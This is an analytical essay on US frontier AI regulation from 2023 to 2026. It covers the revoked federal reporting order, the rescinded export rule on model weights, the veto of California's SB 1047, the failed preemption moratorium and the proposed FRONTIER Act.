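The order lasted just under fifteen months, and companies had to answer the survey for just under twelve of them. The outcome claim was partly false in that period, but only partly, because Congress had passed nothing new. A defender of the 2016 advice could even count the order as a success, since the National Science and Technology Council had recommended adapting existing rules to cover AI, and Biden adapted a statute from 1950. This defense is weaker because the duty ended after a change of president.

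### The revocation and the orders that followed

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. It was the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148. The reasons given there concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and businesses "overburdened" by regulation, but not AI.

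Three days later, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He described the earlier policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

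The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), was blunter, calling Biden's order "dangerous" and saying it imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". The White House argued that the order's requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership.

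In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, the office within NIST that tested frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used regulation and censorship under the guise of national security. The institute had never been a regulator, and it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. The new name showed that "safety" had gone out of favor, but it removed no legal duty.

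The AI Action Plan followed on July 23. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes the plan's focus as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control. According to Time, the plan recommended that agencies revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", on the ground that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists a part of the plan on national security risks from AI, but the plan did not restore mandatory reporting.

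### The export rule on model weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration had also tried to control the most capable models through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", again with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A company would have needed a license or a license exception to send such weights abroad.

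This license requirement went further than the reporting duty in one respect, because the government could have blocked a transfer by refusing a license. It was weaker in other respects. It did not require developers to test their models or stop them from releasing dangerous ones to American customers, and it did not apply to models whose weights the developer had published, which anyone abroad could download.

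The rule took effect immediately, but companies had 120 days to comply with most of it (Thompson Hine, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs*, 2025). On May 13, two days before that period ended, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, with a formal notice and a replacement rule to follow. The control on weights hardly counts against the outcome claim because, although it was legally in force, companies never had to comply with it.

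The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites harm to American innovation, the burden on companies and damage to diplomatic relations as the reasons for rescinding the rule. The department announced stronger export controls on chips the same day, so it was not objecting to export controls in general.

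### The case for repeal and the replies to it

The administration's main argument was that leadership in AI is a matter of national security. If a rival state built the most powerful systems first, it would be of little use to know how American companies had tested theirs. On this view, even a modest burden on the leading companies needs a strong justification, and Biden's order looked like the start of heavier regulation. BIS's list of questions was explicitly open-ended, and the agency expected the number of companies involved to grow. The order also went well beyond frontier safety, into civil rights, labor and consumer protection, which gave an incoming president who disagreed with those aims an ordinary political reason to revoke it.

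The complaint about burden is weak against the reporting duty. Agencies tend to underestimate how much work the rules they want will require, but even ten times BIS's estimate would have been less than the work of two full-time employees per company. "Control over the development of AI" also poorly describes section 4.2, which didn't require companies to get approval for anything. The leadership argument can support reporting, because developers had to disclose, among other things, how well they protected their model weights from theft, and a government worried about foreign rivals would presumably want to know that.

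Trump could have revoked the order's parts on equity and kept the reporting rule. Executive Order 14179 set up a review that could have separated the useful measures from the harmful ones, but he had already revoked the order they depended on. The administration's better argument is about what the rule might have led to, which nobody can now check.

### Whether officials credited self-regulation

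The leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release. If those promises explained the repeal of mandatory reporting, Trump's orders were an obvious place to cite them, but neither order mentions them, nor does the fact sheet. Executive Order 14179 credits free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit with American innovation, not with safety. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an administration that dismantled Biden's policies because it saw them as barriers to innovation.

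The closest the White House came to endorsing self-regulation was the word "unnecessary" in the fact sheet. It could mean that companies were already controlling the risks, but it could equally mean that the risks were small or that existing law was enough, and the White House went on to argue about innovation and leadership instead. Executive orders are short and seldom set out evidence, so this omission shouldn't count for too much. But the timing also suggests that the revocation wasn't a response to better safety practices, since it came on January 20, 2025, the day the new president took office. The Biden administration evidently did not regard the companies' 2023 promises as enough, because it added compulsory reporting about three months after negotiating them.

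By mid-2026 the Trump administration was seeking some of this information itself. In December 2025, in an order mainly about state laws, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models (White House (2025)). On June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine their most capable models before "other trusted partners" get them. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline allowed 90 days and that the final text explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance.

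Under the new arrangement, officials can examine the model themselves, whereas under the 2023 order they had to rely on the developer's account of it. But developers can decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do, and suggests that Congress might consider whether to require testing before release. Officials have not always left decisions about access to the company, however. The report also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

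## The veto of California's SB 1047 and the reasons given for it

In August 2024, while frontier developers still had to answer the federal survey, California's legislature passed a much stronger measure, Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that failed. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. Congress left hardly any record of why it passed no such law, but Newsom explained his veto in a written message. If he thought companies already had the risks under control, he would probably have said so there.

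Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote the bill, drew heavily on Biden's executive order and cited the lack of federal legislation as a reason for California to act.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Biden's order used the same number of operations but had no cost condition. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. These rules applied to developers based outside California if they did business there.

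The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale if a model acting with little human oversight caused it by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

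A developer would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training began, follow it, and publish a redacted copy;
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control;
- assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit;
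- report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours;
- allow employees to report violations or dangerous models to the state without retaliation.

The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Biden's order had no such prohibition.

The attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance or award damages, but the main fines would have applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later fines 30%. For a model just above the cost threshold, that would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

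SB 1047 easily meets the definition of a binding AI safety law, but it would have let companies write their own protocols. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of its rivals. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If those companies were keeping their commitments, the bill should have added little for them beyond audits, paperwork and the risk of a lawsuit.

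### The votes

The Senate passed an early version 32–1 on May 21. Wiener then weakened the bill in response to industry advice. He dropped a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and he replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved it 30–9 the next day.

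Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, three more than an override required, and the Assembly with 48, six fewer than required. Legislators did not override the veto by the November 30 deadline.

### Newsom's objections to the design

Most of the criticism in the veto message concerns how Wiener designed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by the risk they posed. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous.

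Newsom had a point about the thresholds. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of computing operations that brought a model under the law, but it could not have removed the $100 million condition, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed exempt. That is a reason to cover more models, but not to leave the largest ones uncovered in the meantime.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This reasoning favors regulating how AI is used rather than the model itself. That approach suits problems such as bias in hiring, where the regulator can identify the employer, but it suits the harms in SB 1047 less well, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon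 may use the same general-purpose chatbot as a student with a chemistry assignment.

Newsom also objected that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how the abilities and risks of AI systems were developing. He worried about curtailing innovation too, and he opened his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

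Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, since a threshold can cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones. But addressing them would require very different amendments, and Newsom did not propose any.

### Whether he thought enforceable rules were needed

Newsom mostly agreed with Wiener on the need for rules. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and accepted that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He promised to look for a way forward, "including legislation and regulation".

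Some of Newsom's language is vague. "Bad actors" could mean criminals who misuse a model rather than the company that built it, and he did not specify who must adopt safety protocols or whether a law should require them to. Still, he would have had no reason to call for legislation if he thought voluntary protocols were enough.

Newsom did not rely on self-regulation in his veto message. He mentioned neither the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 nor any developer's own safety policy. He described AI companies as a source of California's economic strength and an industry he had a responsibility to regulate. For work already under way, he cited guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by state agencies. The institute's guidance was voluntary, but he presented it as a way to inform policymakers, not as a substitute for law.

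Newsom was also willing to impose binding rules on AI developers in other areas. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) reports that he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days. One requires developers to publish information about their training data, and another requires them to mark AI-generated content and provide tools for identifying it. Neither deals with severe risks, but he probably would not have signed them if he had trusted the industry to govern itself.

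### The opponents and their grounds

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups opposed the bill or raised serious concerns about it. One of their most prominent reasons was a preference for federal law. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that national security and competition with China called for federal regulation of frontier models instead of a "patchwork of state laws". OpenAI said that federal agencies had the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

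In this letter, OpenAI came closer to crediting self-regulation than Newsom did in his message. It cited the voluntary commitments of 2023, which it said reinforced its "existing practices". But it presented them as evidence of federal progress, alongside Biden's order and bills in Congress, and did not claim that the commitments made law unnecessary. The bills it named would have supported the AI Safety Institute, research access and education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to make a model safer.

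Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to having state bodies enforce the bill, though not to the protocol, the audits or the incident reports themselves.

In an unusual step, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the state bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had already argued against it in a letter of August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that there were no standardized tests yet to confirm whether a model could cause critical harm. She also thought the bill neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, in favor of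 hypothetical ones.

The lack of good tests is a serious problem for any law that bans unreasonably dangerous models. A court would have had little basis for deciding what was unreasonable. The lack of tests is a weaker objection to requiring developers to publish a protocol or report a theft, and Lofgren seems to have recognized this. In a second letter, to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) supported whistleblower protection and called the public reporting requirements a positive change. They still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill and defer to Congress. Rivas voted for the bill, according to the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

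Newsom may have taken some of his reasoning from Lofgren. Both wrote of the need "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The shared wording could be a stock phrase, but both also emphasized evidence.

Another major objection concerned open-source development. The bill would have required developers that published their models' weights to take reasonable care over many of the copies that other people altered. The members of Congress called it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do" (quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, expected it to help open-source AI, because he thought safer open models would expose the people who built on them to less liability.

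Lofgren also feared that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. The final text partly addressed this concern, since the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can already withdraw that access.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that the bill's fundamental flaw was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies" in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. If the dangers are imaginary, neither a law nor self-regulation is necessary, so this argument does not support the claim that companies were controlling them. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, took a more moderate position, welcoming the veto but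 calling regulatory efforts to promote AI safety "critical".

### The supporters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, supported the bill, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it. The split partly reflected how seriously they took catastrophic risk. Ng, for example, wanted lawmakers to target particular abuses such as deepfake pornography and to invest in red-teaming.

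The companies' employees had more direct knowledge of whether self-regulation was working. On September 9, at least 113 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. They were a small, self-selected fraction of the workforce, so their views may not have been typical. But the letter shows that some people who had worked under the companies' own rules wanted an outside authority to enforce them.

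Anthropic first proposed substantial amendments. After Wiener revised the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. Musk, who by then ran xAI, also supported the bill, though KQED quoted him as calling it "a tough call". The leading developers were therefore divided over a bill that would have bound all of them.

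### What the polls measured

Most polls found large majorities for the bill, but the results depended heavily on how pollsters described it. Groups with a position on regulation commissioned or ran all of the polls.

| Who ran or paid for the poll | Respondents | Support for the bill or its main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, three polls, July to late August 2024 | Californians | About 59%, 65% and 70% |
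| Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | Californians | 77% |
| Economic Security Project, a co-sponsor | Registered voters nationwide | 78% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | Not specified | 28%, with 46% opposed |

The two sponsors' polls described a requirement to test powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the systems could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. The polls did not mention cost, open-source software or the case for federal action. Few people seem likely to oppose safeguards described this way.

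The Chamber's question was worse. It described a new agency deciding how companies may develop AI models, and start-ups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Critics called the question "badly biased". It was also misleading about the final bill, since few small start-ups could spend $100 million training a model, or even $10 million fine-tuning one.

A gap of 50 percentage points between polls suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion of SB 1047 and reacted to the wording. The polls are better evidence that people liked safety testing in general than that they wanted this bill. They don't suggest that the public was satisfied with self-regulation, but none of the questions addressed that directly.

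### What a veto can show about motive

Newsom had detailed arguments from the industry and could have cited the companies' safety record as a simple reason to veto the bill. Instead, he wrote that the state needed enforceable consequences. This counts against the causal claim, at least for this bill.

The veto message is weaker evidence of Newsom's personal motives. A governor who wants to protect a large local industry may prefer to criticize a bill's design, and powerful members of his own party had asked for the veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a public letter, according to KQED. When Politico linked her opposition to a possible contest between Wiener and Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat, she denied any electoral motive. The message leaves unclear how much such pressures mattered, but it does show which reasons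 Newsom was prepared to defend in public, and he did not argue that self-regulation was adequate.

A weaker version of the causal claim is that companies hold off a law by appearing responsible. OpenAI's references to its commitments fit that version. But the commitments also helped Wiener, who could argue that he was asking companies only for what they had promised. He responded to the veto by saying that voluntary commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

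The votes on SB 1047 are better evidence of demand for a law than the veto is. In each chamber, about three-quarters of the legislators who voted supported binding frontier developers, many of which are based in California. The forecast of no binding law held there in 2024 only because the governor vetoed the bill, so it would be badly wrong to infer from that outcome that legislators saw no need for a law. The votes are weaker evidence of demand in Congress, because Democrats held large majorities in both California chambers and the Assembly's appropriations committee had split along party lines.

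The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 had offered federal action as an alternative. After the veto, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then wrote to Pelosi and her colleagues, asking them to pass the parts of the bill they had praised (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). The expectation of federal action had helped to defeat the bill, but Trump soon revoked Biden's order and Congress passed no substitute.

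### The governor's working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help California develop "workable guardrails" for AI. They were Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice. He wanted them to provide the analysis of frontier models and their risks that he had found missing from SB 1047. He also promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session.

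By December 2024 the project was called the Joint California Policy Working Group (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2024). The California Governor's Office (2025) released the group's report on June 17, 2025. On September 29, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower frontier safety law. The announcement included statements from all three leaders of the group (California Governor's Office, 2025).

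## Attempts to block state AI laws, and the votes on them

Many opponents of SB 1047 had asked California to leave frontier AI to Congress. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from regulating AI, without offering a federal safety law. After they failed twice, President Trump tried to discourage state laws by executive order.

These attempts matter for the forecast because an industry that expected no binding laws would have little reason to seek protection from them. Another, more ordinary explanation is that a company can accept regulation but prefer one set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules.

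### How federal preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute which ones it displaces. Courts can also find that a statute preempts state law by implication, for example because a company could not obey both laws, or because Congress regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

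An agency's rule can also displace state law if it stays within the power Congress gave the agency, but an executive order cannot do so by itself. At a panel in May 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, described Congress as the place "where preemption authority ultimately lies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

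Congress can choose how much state law to displace. A federal law can set a ceiling, which bars states from imposing stricter requirements, or a floor, which allows stricter requirements but not weaker ones. A moratorium blocks state laws for a fixed period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. Congress can also attach conditions to federal grants, so that a state may keep its law but loses the grant money if it does.

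### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. LawAI, a research institute, describes it as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". General laws, such as those on fraud, would still have applied. The House vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium because members were voting on the whole bill.

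Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Senators can challenge provisions that have little to do with the budget, so the moratorium needed a link to federal money. On June 5, the Senate Commerce Committee released a version tied to $500 million in new broadband funding, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports. States that regulated AI would have lost access only to that new fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so a state could have kept its laws by giving up its share.

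Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Her state had passed a law protecting singers' voices and likenesses, which a broad moratorium would have threatened. The compromise would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, such as those on children's safety and artists' likenesses. News of the deal came out on June 30. By the end of that day, Blackburn had abandoned it and become a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a civil liberties group that opposed the moratorium.

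The Senate began voting on Blackburn's amendment at 4:09 a.m. on July 1 and adopted it fifteen minutes later, 99 to 1, according to the floor log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025). Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*.

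The vote count makes senators look more united than they were. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the five-year version had real momentum a day earlier. Once Blackburn withdrew, its supporters had little to gain by publicly backing a losing measure, which is probably why Cruz voted as he did.

The Senate rejected a long ban on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them, but it did not reject preemption in general. Some of the senators who voted to remove the moratorium still wanted federal law to displace state law. In March 2026, Blackburn released a draft AI bill that would preempt state laws that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored Blackburn's amendment, welcomed the vote partly because it would allow senators to work on a national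 framework.

Senators did not vote on frontier safety either. Cantwell's examples of what states could do were laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Some senators may have been defending states' authority without having a firm opinion on AI. But the vote is some evidence against the causal claim. A senator who thought companies were controlling the harms of AI well enough had a chance to block state laws on that ground, and only Tillis voted to block them.

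### The defense bill and the president's order

Supporters of a ban on state AI rules tried again in late 2025 with the annual defense authorization act, which had carried much of Congress's earlier AI legislation. House Republicans failed to attach the ban, Semafor's *Debatable* reports. Trump sided with the industry on the ban, but his party was divided. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, considered a moratorium a mistake and wanted a national standard that would set a minimum.

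On the other side, Nathan Leamer, who ran an advocacy group affiliated with a pro-AI political action committee, warned of about 1,200 "proposals and laws" across the fifty states. He thought they would make compliance nearly impossible for start-ups and help China take the lead. Most of the 1,200 must have been proposals, since the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and only 131 enacted. Many of the enacted laws, like many of those in the AI Index's counts, do not bind developers.

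Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the task force was to sue on the grounds that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.

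The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program that funds purposes other than building networks. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and their own use of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, but frontier safety was not one of the listed exceptions.

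None of this could void a state law. The order could work only if federal lawyers won in court or states backed down to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of funds. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wrote four days later that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

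### Pressure on the states in 2026

The clearest case of federal pressure on a frontier safety bill was in Republican-controlled Utah. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. It covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These larger developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Any with popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan.

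On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's AI bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes this wording from a report by The Next Web. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June, the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary. Voters may have had reasons unrelated to the bill, so the result suggests at most that sponsoring it did not ruin his standing with them.

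The letter is hard to reconcile with a wish for one national standard, because no federal standard existed for HB 286 to disrupt. The administration could reply that one was coming. Five weeks later, on March 20, it published a legislative framework that again sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Around the same time, the White House and House Republican leaders hoped to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

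Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act mainly addressed discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring, so it was not a frontier safety law. Colorado then replaced it with a law based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they did not establish that federal law preempted the original act, because no court had ruled on them before it was replaced.

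The Federal Trade Commission tried a different legal argument. On July 1, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Any state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law, so the dispute is over whether a conflict exists when Congress has passed no statute on the subject. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, but courts need not agree. EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law.

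Federal pressure did not stop every state from regulating AI. In May, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

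The figure depends on three assumptions: state laws slow the adoption of AI, faster adoption would make the economy more productive, and the government would tax the additional income. It is therefore not an estimate of what companies spend to comply with state laws. The assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. If federal taxes take about 17% of national income, $561 billion in revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion of additional output over the decade, or a little under 1% of the country's total.

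An effect of that size is possible if AI transforms the economy and state laws noticeably slow it down. But a small change in the assumed delay would change the total by many billions, and the delay is the hardest part to measure. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a frontier safety law, which would apply to a handful of companies and mostly leave businesses free to adopt AI as they liked.

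### A federal law in exchange for preemption

By mid-2026, House supporters of preemption were offering concessions in exchange for it. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

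The draft's main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following it. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both the duties and the block on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Although the draft would have displaced recent state frontier laws, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that its sections on transparency, audits and whistleblowers borrowed heavily from them.

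Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the technology industry would use the provision to get state measures struck down in court. LawAI also opposed the draft as written, but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The draft faced a different problem at the White House, which Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described as skeptical of any approach that places strict requirements on companies.

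Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft and introduced its frontier safety provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill had six sponsors by September, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and places greater duties on larger developers. The revenue and spending figures in the table are totals for the previous 36 months.

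| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, including any risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
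| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are adequate |

These duties meet the definition of a binding AI safety law. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

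The bill also differs from SB 1047 in who judges safety. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but a Commerce official would set minimum requirements for them, and the licensed organizations would assess whether the results were good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite considerable risk. Commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

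Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The provision is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

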